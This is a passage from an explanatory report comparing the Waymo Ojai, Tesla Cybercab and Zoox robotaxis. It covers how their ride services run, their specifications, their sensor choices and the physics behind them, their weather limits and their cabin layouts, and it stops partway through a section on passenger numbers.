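# Waymo Ojai, Tesla Cybercab and Zoox: three purpose-built robotaxis compared

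## The three vehicles and how a robotaxi service runs

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire with no human driver. Most robotaxis on US roads began as consumer cars, such as the Jaguar I-PACE electric crossover, to which operators added sensors and computers. By September 2026, three vehicles designed as robotaxis were also carrying paying passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the Ojai, a van for four riders. Tesla runs the Cybercab, a two-seat coupe. Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs a small four-seat vehicle, also called Zoox, that drives equally well in either direction.

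A purpose-built robotaxi here means a vehicle that its maker designed, or substantially redesigned, for driverless ride-hailing. A driverless car doesn't need a driver's seat, and a company that owns its whole fleet cares about things a private buyer rarely considers, such as how long the cabin takes to clean or how many hours the car can work between charges. The three companies made quite different choices about sensors, cabins, manual controls and factories. Those choices affect each vehicle's cost, safety and passenger capacity, and how fast its maker can put more on the road.

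### A ride from start to finish

California requires any company that charges for driverless rides to write a passenger safety plan. Waymo's plan, filed with the state's public utilities regulator in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), covers both the Jaguar and the Ojai and describes a ride in some detail. Zoox and Tesla may handle some steps differently, but any robotaxi company has to follow roughly the same ones.

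The rider starts by entering a destination in a phone app. According to Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app shows the price before the rider books. Waymo bases that price on the most direct route and does not change it if the car has to take another, though prices can go up at busy times. The company's software then assigns a car and sends it to the pickup point. Waymo customers cannot request an Ojai but may be assigned one, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). The drive to the pickup point adds empty miles, driven without a passenger, which cost the company money and earn nothing.

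When the car arrives, its roof display shows two letters and a color so the rider can identify it. The rider can also make it chime or honk. Unlocking the car in the app or walking up to it releases the door handles on the Jaguar and activates a door button on the Ojai. Inside, a screen shows a reminder to buckle up and buttons to start the trip, call for help or pull over.

From there, the automated driving system (the sensors, computers and software that do all the driving) takes over. It works only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, hours and weather in which it is allowed or able to drive itself. California has approved a broad domain for Waymo that includes freeways and city streets, every speed limit, all hours, rain and fog, but excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo can narrow this domain whenever it likes. Engadget's *Waymo Ojai vans are now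 available for all riders in three cities* reports that the company stopped using freeways in May 2026, after some cars drove into closed construction zones, and resumed in July. If a car meets conditions outside its domain, it is supposed to bring itself to a low-risk state, for instance by pulling over.

When a driverless car needs more information about its surroundings to proceed, it sends a request to remote assistance, human staff who advise it from a distance. They can look through its cameras and suggest, say, a way around an obstruction, but the automated driving system still does the driving. Waymo says that staff usually respond within seconds, and that in most cases during everyday driving the car continues without help. As a narrow exception, a separate response team can remotely move a stuck car a very short distance at very low speed, for example out of a freeway lane and onto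 the shoulder. If that also fails, Waymo can send a roadside crew or a tow truck and hail the riders another car. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) lists a similar function, "teleguidance", among the company's daily operations.

These arrangements deal with one car at a time, and it is less clear how well they work when many cars need help at once. San Diego's public transit agency raised this concern in a protest against Waymo's expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block streets and trolley tracks, and cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. State staff rejected the protest as outside the scope of their review, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). But before approving the plan, they required Waymo to explain how it protects riders during major disruptions.

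Taxi drivers do more than drive, and a robotaxi company has to handle their other tasks without them. Waymo uses cabin cameras to check that the car is clean and that riders follow the rules. Support agents can speak to riders who leave their seat belts off. The system looks for a legal and reasonably convenient place to stop at drop-off and warns riders about approaching cyclists as they open the door. If someone leaves a phone behind, the car plays a message through its outside speakers.

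After drop-off, the car takes another request, waits, or drives to a depot for charging and cleaning, which adds more empty miles. How often it has to go depends partly on the vehicle. Zoox's vehicle can run for up to 16 hours on a single charge, according to the company's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025). Measuring endurance in hours rather than miles makes sense for a fleet operator, because a car that lasts through the busy part of the day can charge at night. Waymo told Smart Cities Dive that the Ojai has a bigger battery than the Jaguar, charges faster and is easier to clean, but gave no figures.

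In this report's cost comparisons, a passenger mile is a mile driven with at least one passenger aboard, however many there are. A mile driven by a full Ojai counts as one passenger mile, as does a mile driven by a Cybercab with a single rider.

### Where the vehicles came from

The Ojai came out of a partnership announced in 2021 between Waymo and Zeekr, an electric-car brand of the Chinese group Geely, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Zeekr builds the body, battery and motors in Ningbo, China. Waymo then installs the sensors, computers and communications equipment in Mesa, Arizona. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cleared the vehicle for driverless use in November 2025. On 28 May 2026, Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced the first public rides, which were free for selected riders in San Francisco,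 Phoenix and Los Angeles. To charge for driverless rides in California, Waymo needed a second approval from the state's utilities commission, which it received on 14 August. Within a week, Waymo had opened the Ojai to all its customers in those three cities.

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024. On 17 February 2026, the company announced that the first one had come off the line at its Texas factory (Kothari, *Tesla Begins Cybercab Production. Now Comes The Hard Part*). Quartz (2026), however, describes that car as a single prototype and puts the start of volume production in April. Commercial rides in Austin began on 3 September 2026.

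Zoox is the oldest of the three projects. The company dates from 2014, and Amazon bought it in June 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion, according to Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era*. Zoox showed the vehicle to the public that December. By the summer of 2026 it was giving free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, but it could not charge for them until the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, granted it a temporary exemption from some of the standards for new vehicles. The exemption began on 31 July, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August.

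Zoox took more than five and a half years to go from unveiling its vehicle to charging fares, and Tesla took just under two, but all three vehicles opened to ordinary paying customers within about four weeks of each other. As of early December 2026, none has carried them for four full months, so there is little record of how they perform.

### Specifications

The figures below come from the makers or from regulatory filings where those exist. A dash means the figure does not appear in the company and regulatory material cited here.

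| | Waymo Ojai | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riders | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Doors | Sliding | Two doors | Subway-style, do not swing out |
| Length | – | – | 3,630 mm (11.9 ft) |
| Weight, empty | – | 3,113 lb (1,412 kg) | – |
| Maximum loaded weight | – | 3,730 lb (1,692 kg) | 6,614 lb (3,000 kg) |
| Battery | 93 kWh (press report) | 47.6 kWh | 133 kWh (2020 figure) |
| Range on one charge | – | 418 miles in the laboratory; official rating probably about 290 | Up to 16 hours |
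| Top speed | – | – | 75 mph in either direction |
| Sensor types | Lidar, radar, cameras | Cameras | Lidar, radar, cameras |
| Manual controls | Steering wheel; pedals inferred | None; Tesla also builds a version with a steering wheel | None |
| Place of manufacture | Ningbo, China; completed in Mesa, Arizona | Texas | United States |

The Cybercab's numbers are the most reliable, because Tesla had to file them with the Environmental Protection Agency, which certifies the range of electric cars. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Cybercab Specs Are Public* (2026) lists a 326-volt battery with a capacity of 146 ampere-hours, and multiplying the two gives 47.6 kWh. The 418-mile range is a raw test result. Vlad (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab's full specs are now out*, notes that the agency usually multiplies such results by about 0.7 to allow for real driving, which would give about 292 miles. CleanTechnica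 also reports an efficiency of 165 watt-hours per mile, which would give a similar range of about 288 miles from a 47.6 kWh battery.

Much less information is available for the Ojai. The 93 kWh battery figure comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026), not from Waymo. Zoox gave its battery figure at the vehicle's launch, which Electrek (2020) covered, so the cars now in service may differ.

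Hogan's *Full Tesla Cybercab Specs* calls the Cybercab the lightest electric vehicle on the US market. At maximum loaded weight, a Zoox is almost 1.8 times as heavy as a Cybercab, and its battery has 2.8 times the capacity. But the Zoox has twice as many seats, so its maximum loaded weight per seat is lower, at 750 kg compared with 846 kg for the Cybercab. Whether the extra seats justify the added weight depends on how often passengers use them.

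### How purpose-built they are

Zoox has the clearest claim to being purpose-built. It developed the vehicle, the driving system and the ride service together, put the passengers on two benches facing each other, and left out everything a human would need to drive. The vehicle fits existing categories so poorly that Zoox had to list it as a "sedan" in its letter to the federal regulator.

The Cybercab also qualifies, with a small reservation. Tesla designed it to run without a steering wheel or pedals, but Quartz reports that the company has also been assembling a version with a steering wheel. The Cybercab runs Full Self-Driving, the software package Tesla also offers on its passenger cars, where a human still has to supervise it.

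It is arguable whether the Ojai is purpose-built. Waymo presents it as a vehicle designed for driverless ride-hailing, while InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* describes a heavily modified version of an existing Zeekr electric vehicle. Waymo gives some support to the second description in a filing to California regulators, where it states in a footnote that "Ojai" is a new name for the "Zeekr vehicle platform".

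The version in service also keeps its steering wheel. Smart Cities Dive states this directly, and Waymo's documents are consistent with it. Under the safety plan, riders must not touch the steering wheel or gear shift, and police can switch a car to manual mode and drive it away. The plan makes no exception to either rule for the Ojai, although it distinguishes between the two models where they differ, as with the door handles. The manual mode makes it safe to infer that the Ojai has pedals too.

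The Ojai still counts as a purpose-built robotaxi. Waymo and Zeekr gave it a flat floor, a low step, sliding doors and passenger screens, which is a substantial redesign. But it is a conservative example of the category because a person can still drive it. This makes it easier to move when something goes wrong, although riders may not use the driver's seat.

### New vehicles in mixed fleets

Waymo still runs Jaguar I-PACEs and Tesla still runs Model Ys, its ordinary electric crossover, so company-wide figures are a poor guide to the new vehicles. In January 2026 Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless rides a week, before any member of the public had ridden in an Ojai. The 20 million trips it cited when it launched the Ojai in May were also in its earlier cars, except for any rides employees had taken in Ojais. By August the commercial fleet included about 300 Ojais, according to AutoTechInsight's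 *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Quartz (2026) had put the total fleet at roughly 4,000 vehicles in May.

Waymo's fleet will stay mixed for some time. The company had about 1,000 more Jaguars on order when InsideEVs spoke to it, and the ones already on the road can run for hundreds of thousands more miles. Sorting Waymo's results by generation of driving system would not fully isolate the Ojai's, because Waymo is also putting the sixth-generation system, which the Ojai introduced, into the Hyundai Ioniq 5, a consumer car.

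When the first Cybercab left the factory in February 2026, Tesla's ride service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area used Model Ys, most with a human safety monitor aboard. Kothari cites an independent tracker that counted only seven truly driverless Teslas in Austin at that point. Tesla's ride totals and crash rates from before September 2026 therefore describe largely supervised Model Ys rather than Cybercabs.

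Zoox's passenger service uses the vehicle described here, so it mostly avoids this problem. But its ride totals combine paid trips with the free ones it gave before August 2026, and people may well use a free service differently from a paid one.

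## Sensors: lidar, radar and cameras against cameras alone

The main technical disagreement between the three companies is over how a car should detect its surroundings. Tesla uses only cameras, while Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras are cheap and record color and fine detail, but they don't measure distance directly, so Tesla's software has to work it out from the images. The companies disagree about whether software can do that well enough at night and in bad weather, and whether the other sensors are worth their cost.

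### What each vehicle carries

The Ojai has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of outside microphones, according to Waymo (2024). Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the Jaguar has 29 cameras and five lidars, and that the Ojai has 42% fewer sensors overall. The 42% figure is consistent with the Jaguar also having six radars, since the total number of cameras, lidars and radars would then fall from 40 to 23, with cameras making up 16 of the 17 sensors removed.

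Waymo can use fewer cameras because its new ones have 17 megapixels each. It would need more cameras to cover the same surroundings at 5 or 8 megapixels, according to Waymo (2026). A 17-megapixel image has 3.4 times as many pixels as a 5-megapixel one, or about 1.8 times as many from side to side. If both cameras cover the same angle, a pedestrian 90 meters from the sharper camera fills about as many pixels as a pedestrian 50 meters from the other. Waymo could use the extra pixels to recognize things farther away or to have each camera cover a wider angle. The smaller number of cameras suggests that it widened the angle at least somewhat.

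The short-range lidars overlap with the cameras' field of view, so the software can attach an accurate distance to what appears in an image. Waymo cites opening car doors as a case where centimeters matter. Waymo also says the microphones around the central sensor dome often pick up a siren, and which way it is moving, before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

Waymo says its overlapping fields of view reach up to 500 meters. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports that the Ojai can identify objects at that distance in darkness. Identifying an object that far away is much harder than having it within a sensor's field of view, so Waymo's narrower claim is safer to rely on.

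Tesla has published less about the Cybercab's sensors, and the camera count depends partly on photographs. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) shows cameras on the front fenders and in the pillars behind the doors. Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab vs. Waymo in Austin* describes close-up pictures of two forward-facing cameras behind the windshield. There is also a camera at the rear, and Teslarati reported after the 2024 unveiling that the car would have another in the front bumper. If the production car has that one, the total is eight. ClubAlfa's *Drone reveals what’s hiding under the Tesla Cybercab’s hood* gives seven, based on footage shot over the factory.

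Teslarati's *Tesla is making a change to its exterior cameras* reports that Tesla's current passenger cars use 5-megapixel cameras. The Cybercab may well use the same ones. The article also reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not expect the company's next in-car computer, AI5, to be in wide use until 2027. The first Cybercabs therefore probably run on its predecessor, AI4.

A robotaxi may drive all day without anyone checking its cameras for dirt, so Tesla has given the Cybercab camera washers. Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Camera Washers Caught in Action at Giga Texas* (2026) describes a video from March in which jets of fluid clean the side, pillar and rear cameras. According to Teslarati, Tesla's customer cars typically lack washers on the side and rear cameras, although the company has added them to its Model Y robotaxis. The Cybercab's washer fluid comes from an oversized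 tank in the space where other Teslas have a front trunk.

The two forward cameras sit behind the windshield, so the glass has to stay clear too. That is probably why Cybercab riders cannot turn the ventilation off completely. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) says air may keep flowing "to help maintain visibility for Cybercab".

Zoox puts its sensors in four identical pods, one at each corner of the vehicle. Each pod has a 270-degree field of view, according to Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026). A box blocks a quarter of the view from a sensor at its corner, which leaves 270 degrees. Fast Company Middle East reports that the engineers made the pods stick out from the body to keep the vehicle from blocking them.

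With this layout, the views of Zoox's pods overlap a lot. At a distance, each direction is in the blocked quarter of only one pod, so the other three cover it. Right beside the vehicle, only the two pods on that side have a clear view. Driving Vision News reports that at least two pods cover each area, and often three do. If one pod fails, at least one other still covers the same spot.

The pods also have thermal cameras, which detect heat from people, animals and engines and so need no light. In Scale AI's *How Zoox builds autonomous vehicles from the wheels up*, a Zoox speaker listed long-wave infrared (thermal) cameras among the pod's sensors. When Zoox unveiled the vehicle, the manufacturer FLIR Systems confirmed in a statement carried by Yole Group that it would supply them. The evidence for microphones is weaker and comes from The American Bazaar, which reports that Zoox uses them to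 hear emergency vehicles.

Zoox (2025) gives the vehicle's sensing range as over 150 meters in all directions. That is much less than Waymo's 500 meters, but it's enough to stop from Zoox's top speed of 75 mph if the software detects the obstacle and starts braking within about a second. Braking from that speed at 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity, takes about 115 meters. A stop that hard is unpleasant for passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's letter permitting Zoox's free rides (NHTSA, 2025) required the company to report any braking above 0.5 g.

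### How each sensor measures distance

Lidar has the simplest method. It sends out a pulse of laser light, waits for the reflection and converts the delay into a distance:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

The division by two accounts for the light traveling out and back. Light covers 300 meters in a microsecond, so a reflection that returns after one microsecond came from something 150 meters away. A timing error of one nanosecond, a thousandth of a microsecond, shifts the result by 15 centimeters at any distance. A lidar sends out many pulses in different directions to build a cloud of points that shows the shape and position of whatever reflected the pulses.

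A lidar supplies its own light, so it works on unlit roads, but it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. Raindrops and fog scatter its laser light, which weakens the reflection from a car ahead and adds false reflections from the water in the air. Lidar also has trouble with very shiny surfaces. Waymo redesigned its lidar partly to avoid distortion near highly reflective signs and to get through heavy spray on freeways.

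Radar times reflections in much the same way, using radio waves, but it also measures speed directly. Waves that bounce off an approaching object come back at a slightly higher frequency, and waves that bounce off a receding one at a slightly lower frequency. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren drop in pitch as an ambulance passes. For a radar, the change is:

frequency shift = 2 × speed × radar frequency / speed of light

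Car radars commonly operate at about 77 gigahertz. When a car approaches at 30 meters per second (67 mph), the Doppler effect raises the frequency of the reflected signal by about 15,400 hertz, which electronics can easily measure. A camera has to compare at least two images to work out a speed. The Doppler shift depends only on movement toward or away from the radar, so a pedestrian walking straight across the road ahead produces almost none.

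Radar also works well in fog. At 77 gigahertz, its waves are about 4 millimeters long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through with little loss. Waymo (2020) said that radar can measure an object's velocity even in rain, fog and snow.

But such long waves produce a coarse picture. A radar with an antenna 10 centimeters wide can separate two objects only if they are at least roughly 2 degrees apart, which is about 4 meters at a distance of 100 meters. That is wider than a traffic lane, so the radar might not show whether a stopped truck is in the car's own lane or on the shoulder. Waymo designed its imaging radars to produce a denser map that includes each object's size as well as its distance and speed.

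A camera records the direction and color of light but not how far the light has traveled. Software can estimate distance with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in this case many images for which the correct distances are known. The network learns which clues predict distance, such as how large a familiar object looks, where it touches the road and how it moves from one frame to the next.

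Software can estimate an object's distance from its apparent size in a camera image if it has the correct real size. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels (a measure of magnification), a car 1.8 meters wide covers 72 pixels at 50 meters and 36 pixels at 100 meters. If the software uses that width for a car that is actually 1.7 meters wide, its estimate is off by almost 6 meters at 100 meters. Unusual objects, such as a piece of machinery that has fallen off a truck, have no familiar size to use in the estimate.

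Stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side, gives a rough idea of how quickly errors grow with distance. The two cameras record the same object in slightly different places, and the shift between the images shrinks as the object gets farther away. The error in the resulting distance is approximately:

distance error = Z² × pixel error / (focal length × baseline)

Z is the distance to the object, and the baseline is the gap between the cameras. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.2 meters, the shift at 50 meters is 8 pixels. If the software can measure the shift to within a quarter of a pixel, or about 3% of it, the distance could be wrong by about 3%, or 1.6 meters. Doubling the distance quadruples the error in meters. At 100 meters the shift is only 4 pixels, a quarter of a pixel is about 6% of it, and the distance could be wrong by 6.3 meters.

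| Distance to object | Lidar round trip | Shift between stereo images | Stereo distance error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 0.07 microseconds | 40 pixels | 0.06 m |
| 50 m | 0.33 microseconds | 8 pixels | 1.6 m |
| 100 m | 0.67 microseconds | 4 pixels | 6.3 m |
| 150 m | 1.00 microseconds | 2.7 pixels | 14 m |

Tesla's network does not compute depth this way, so these numbers are not estimates of the Cybercab's accuracy. A trained network can combine many clues and may do better than the formula, or worse with objects unlike those in its training data. It can also compare successive frames as the car moves, much like placing two cameras farther apart. This helps least with objects straight ahead, because they hardly change position in the image as the car approaches. With any method, distant objects cover few pixels, and a small error in the image causes a large error in the estimated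 distance.

Errors in estimating distance matter more at higher speeds. Braking at 0.5 g from 45 mph takes about 41 meters, so a car that misjudges the distance to an obstacle 100 meters ahead by 6 meters still has plenty of room, and its estimate will improve as it gets closer. From 65 mph the same braking takes about 86 meters, and a 6-meter error uses up almost half of the remaining 14 meters. In city traffic, a moderate error in distance is therefore less dangerous than failing to detect the object at all.

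### What a second kind of sensor adds

The main argument for using several kinds of sensor is that one can detect what another misses. Engineers call this sensor redundancy.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000, and the car responds if either detects something. If a miss by the camera makes a miss by the lidar no more likely, both will miss one object in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). In practice, some conditions affect both sensors. If a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the lidar, such as thick fog, both will miss about one object in 10,000 (1/1,000 × 1/10).

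The lidar still cuts misses by a factor of ten, but the miss rate is 100 times higher than the first calculation suggested. The shared causes account for nearly all the remaining misses, so improving the lidar's performance in clear weather would hardly help. Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as radar, which still works in fog, would help much more.

Extra cameras can only partly replace other sensors. If a stone breaks one camera, another may cover part of the same area, but darkness, low sun and fog can affect several cameras at once. Waymo's cameras have their own cleaning systems, yet the company still describes lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is limited.

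Zoox's design has to protect against two situations in which several sensors fail together. Each pod holds several kinds of sensor close together, so a splash of mud could cover all of them. Overlapping coverage from other pods guards against that. Fog surrounds all four pods, so the vehicle then depends on radar and, to some extent, the thermal cameras.

No arrangement of sensors protects against a mistake in the software that interprets their data. Zoox's robotaxis carry four kinds of sensor. But in July 2026 the company recalled the software on its 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that one of the vehicles had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas the month before.

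### The case for cameras alone

Musk's best-known argument for using cameras alone is that people drive by sight. Contrary Research quotes him as saying on an earnings call in early 2025, "Obviously, humans drive without shooting lasers out of their eyes." Signs, signals and lane markings are designed for human vision, and people drive using little else. If a car has cameras covering every direction and software that interprets the images as well as a person does, it should be able to do the same.

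Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but not that today's cameras and computers are good enough. A person uses a lifetime of general knowledge to interpret a blurry shape on the road, and a neural network may have no equivalent. People also crash, often when they cannot see well. Waymo makes this point by asking readers to remember how hard it is to drive on a dark freeway in rain or snow. A company that wants its robotaxis to be much safer than human drivers has a reason to give them senses that humans lack.

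Cost is a more straightforward advantage of using cameras alone. Contrary Research cites a 2024 estimate of $400 for the sensors on a Tesla and $12,700 for those on Waymo's Jaguar. But the estimate predates the Ojai's public launch and describes Waymo's older system. The Ojai has fewer sensors, and Waymo says that lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years as carmakers have begun to fit it to consumer vehicles. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* argues that the outcome of the dispute will affect how fast robotaxis can spread, because serving the US market alone would take millions of vehicles.

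Tesla argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In an August 2025 post on X, Musk argued that when lidar or radar readings conflict with those from the cameras, the ambiguity increases risk. He added that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

This argument has some merit. The redundancy calculation above counted only missed objects, but sensors also report objects that are not there. Suppose the camera and the lidar each make this error once in every 1,000 checks. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake needlessly about twice in 1,000 checks, and braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. A car that brakes only when both report one will almost never brake needlessly, but it will miss nearly two real objects in 1,000, which is worse than using one sensor. Adding a lidar helps only if the software combines the two signals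 well.

Waymo combines the sensors more flexibly than either of those rules would. Waymo (2021) describes sensor fusion as a way to raise the system's confidence in its detections, with lidar supplying depth and shape and cameras supplying visual features. Software of this kind can learn to rely more on radar in fog and more on cameras for identifying the color of a traffic light. Disagreement between sensors is also useful. If radar detects something solid where the camera shows only gray, that is a reason for the car to slow down. A car with only cameras would have to recognize from the image itself that the image was unreliable.

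Tesla once took a similar view. Its website promoted a forward-facing radar that provided data "on a redundant wavelength" and could see through heavy rain, fog and dust, according to a passage preserved in a discussion on IPVM, a site about security cameras. The company began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Software for interpreting images had improved a great deal in the meantime, so the change doesn't prove that the earlier position was right. But radar still has the physical advantage Tesla described, because radio waves pass through fog that blocks light.

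Experiments on recorded drives support the idea that the sensors complement each other. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested neural networks on nuScenes, a public collection of camera, lidar and radar data from drives in Boston and Singapore. In rain, its network with cameras and lidar scored 10.7 points higher at detecting objects than a lidar-only network, on a 100-point scale. At night, adding lidar to a camera-only network raised its score for labeling the layout of the road and its surroundings by 12.8 points, a larger gain than in daytime.

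So the cameras made up for the lidar's problems in rain, and the lidar made up for the cameras' problems in the dark. The robotaxis would not necessarily see gains of the same size, because the networks are several years old and were trained on far less driving than Waymo or Tesla has recorded. The scores also measure how well a network labels a scene rather than how often a car crashes.

It is fairly clear, then, that cameras, lidar and radar together can detect more than cameras alone, but much less clear that a robotaxi needs all three. A camera-only car can compensate for poor visibility as a careful driver would, by slowing down or pulling over. If it does so reliably, leaving out lidar and radar means fewer hours of service rather than more crashes. This would require software that detects when visibility is too poor for the cameras, and an operator willing to lose business in bad weather.

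### The weather each service accepts

Zoox's limits are the best documented, at least for the period before it began charging fares. NHTSA's August 2025 letter allowed free demonstration rides and set out the conditions in which the vehicles could not operate:

- heavy rain, snow, sleet, freezing rain or hail
- heavy fog, haze or smoke
- wind above 25 mph, whether steady or in repeated gusts
- very wet, flooded or icy pavement
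- pavement hidden by large puddles, snow, sand, gravel, leaves or other debris

The letter also restricted the vehicles to roads with posted speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City, California, and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. A vehicle could temporarily depart from these rules to react safely if conditions changed suddenly during a trip.

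Some of these limits have little to do with the sensors. Ice lengthens braking distances however well the car detects what is ahead, and strong wind pushes on a tall vehicle. The list is closer to a cautious regulator's starting point for a new kind of vehicle than to a measure of what Zoox's lidar and radar can handle. NHTSA also required Zoox to include the weather in its monthly reports of events such as system failures and hard braking.

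That letter expired on 4 August 2026. The temporary exemption that allows Zoox to charge fares had taken effect a few days earlier and runs until 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA sets conditions under the exemption through Operational Authorizations, which it may update and expand as Zoox's technology matures. In March, NHTSA explained in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) that it could change the operating terms through later letters, which it would make public. The 2025 list therefore records where Zoox started and can't be relied on to show what its paid service accepts now.

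The exemption also covers parts of the federal standards for windshield wipers and defrosters, according to NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. Those standards exist so that a driver can see the road, but nobody needs to look through the glass to drive a Zoox. The equipment that cleans the sensor pods does the equivalent job. A Zoox representative told The Robot Report that the robotaxi and the company's test cars share hardware, including sensor cleaning technology.

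Waymo's permission in California is much broader, covering rain and fog but not widespread snow or ice. Waymo says the Ojai's driving system can expand into places with extreme winter weather, and InsideEVs reported in May 2026 that the company planned to enter markets with regular snow for the first time this year.

Flooded streets have given Waymo more trouble than rain or fog. In May 2026 it suspended service in several cities (six according to InsideEVs, five according to The Next Web) because its cars struggled with flooding. The Next Web also reports that a software patch had failed to stop cars from driving into standing water. Flooding is difficult for cameras, lidar and radar alike. A camera or lidar may detect the surface of a puddle, but neither can reliably measure its depth, so the software has to judge from other clues whether to drive through. More lidar would not solve this,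 so Waymo's trouble with flooding is weak evidence for either side of the dispute over relying on cameras alone.

Tesla has been more cautious about bad weather in its terms than in its promotion. When it opened its Model Y service in Austin in June 2025, it warned early riders that bad weather could limit or interrupt rides. On 7 September 2026, four days after commercial Cybercab rides began, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted a video of a Cybercab driving in the rain and wrote that the company's robotaxis "work equally well in the rain", according to Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026). The video is evidence that the car can drive in at least some rain, but to show that it works equally well, Tesla would have to publish how often its cars miss objects, brake needlessly or need help in wet and dry conditions.

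Darkness is a fairer test of cameras alone, and Cybercabs drive at night, though not all night. Basenor describes a rider in Austin who had to switch to Waymo after the Cybercab service stopped at 10 pm. That cutoff left about two hours of service after sunset in early September, and would leave more than four in early December, when the sun sets at about 5:30 pm. Tesla may have had reasons for the cutoff unrelated to sensors, such as staffing or charging.

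## Seats, doors and driving in both directions

Tesla gave the Cybercab two seats because it expects nearly all its customers to travel alone or in pairs. The Waymo Ojai and the Zoox robotaxi both carry four people, but the Ojai seats them much as an ordinary car does, while Zoox passengers face each other. A smaller cabin saves money on every trip, but whether it is the better choice depends on how many people need a larger one and how hard it is to serve them some other way.

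### The three cabins

The Ojai has the most conventional interior of the three. It has two seats in front and three behind, according to Wikipedia's *Waymo Ojai*, and riders may not use the driver's seat. Waymo allows up to four riders in its vehicles, so a full party needs the front passenger seat and all three back seats. Waymo lowers the limit to three on the rare trips when one of its specialists comes along. When Business Insider (2026) tested the Ojai, one person sat in front and did not feel cramped.

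The Ojai has an unused seat partly because of the law. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo’s new Zeekr-made Ojai robotaxi starts public rides in CA and AZ* that early concepts for the vehicle had no steering wheel, and that Waymo added one to meet current regulations. Without the wheel, the Ojai might have room for a fifth rider.

Waymo compares the Ojai's sliding doors to an elevator's. The low step and flat floor make it easier to get in and out, and riders can steady themselves on a handle built into the seat. The three screens adapt to where people sit. Someone riding alone in the right rear seat, for example, gets the full controls there, according to Waymo (2026).

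The Cybercab is 1,408 mm (55 inches) tall, much lower than the Zoox at 1,936 mm (76 inches). Its two doors swing outward and upward. The door nearer the rider opens automatically when the car detects the phone that booked the ride, and closes once the rider has buckled up. The two riders share one touchscreen. Their seats recline separately but slide forward and back together, so a tall rider and a short one have to use the same position.

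Teslarati quotes a Tesla engineer on why the Cybercab has only two seats. A two-seater can be more aerodynamic, and the Cybercab has roughly half as many parts as Tesla's Model 3 sedan. It is also easier to clean automatically, because the seats look like a single bench and there are fewer doors to reach through.

Zoox puts two seats at each end of the cabin, facing the middle. Every rider gets a touchscreen, a charging pad and a cup holder. Rogelberg's *Amazon’s ride-hailing exec wants to move people around in robotaxis* (2025) quotes Zoox's co-founder Jesse Levinson, who calls the layout "dramatically more social" for friends. That may well be true, but the layout has no social benefit for someone riding alone, who faces an empty bench.

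On paper, the Cybercab, the smallest of the three cars, offers the most luggage space per rider. Its trunk holds 572 liters (20.2 cubic feet) and up to 220 pounds. Tesla says two checked bags and two carry-ons will fit, or one of each per rider. Waymo's fleet-wide rules allow up to four riders a total of 200 pounds of luggage, and either three carry-ons or two large checked bags. Those rules probably understate the Ojai's capacity. Business Insider's testers put two checked bags and two carry-ons in the trunk, and easily fitted two more carry-ons in the passenger row.

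According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), suitcases go on the floor in front of the riders, and belongings may shift during the ride. Four riders with suitcases would crowd the floor.

### How many people share a ride

Tesla justifies the Cybercab's two seats largely by saying that 90% of miles are driven with one or two people aboard. Elon Musk and Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, gave that figure on the company's earnings call of 28 January 2026, which MarketBeat (2026) transcribed. According to Teslarati, Musk added that Tesla would eventually make far more Cybercabs than all its other vehicles combined.

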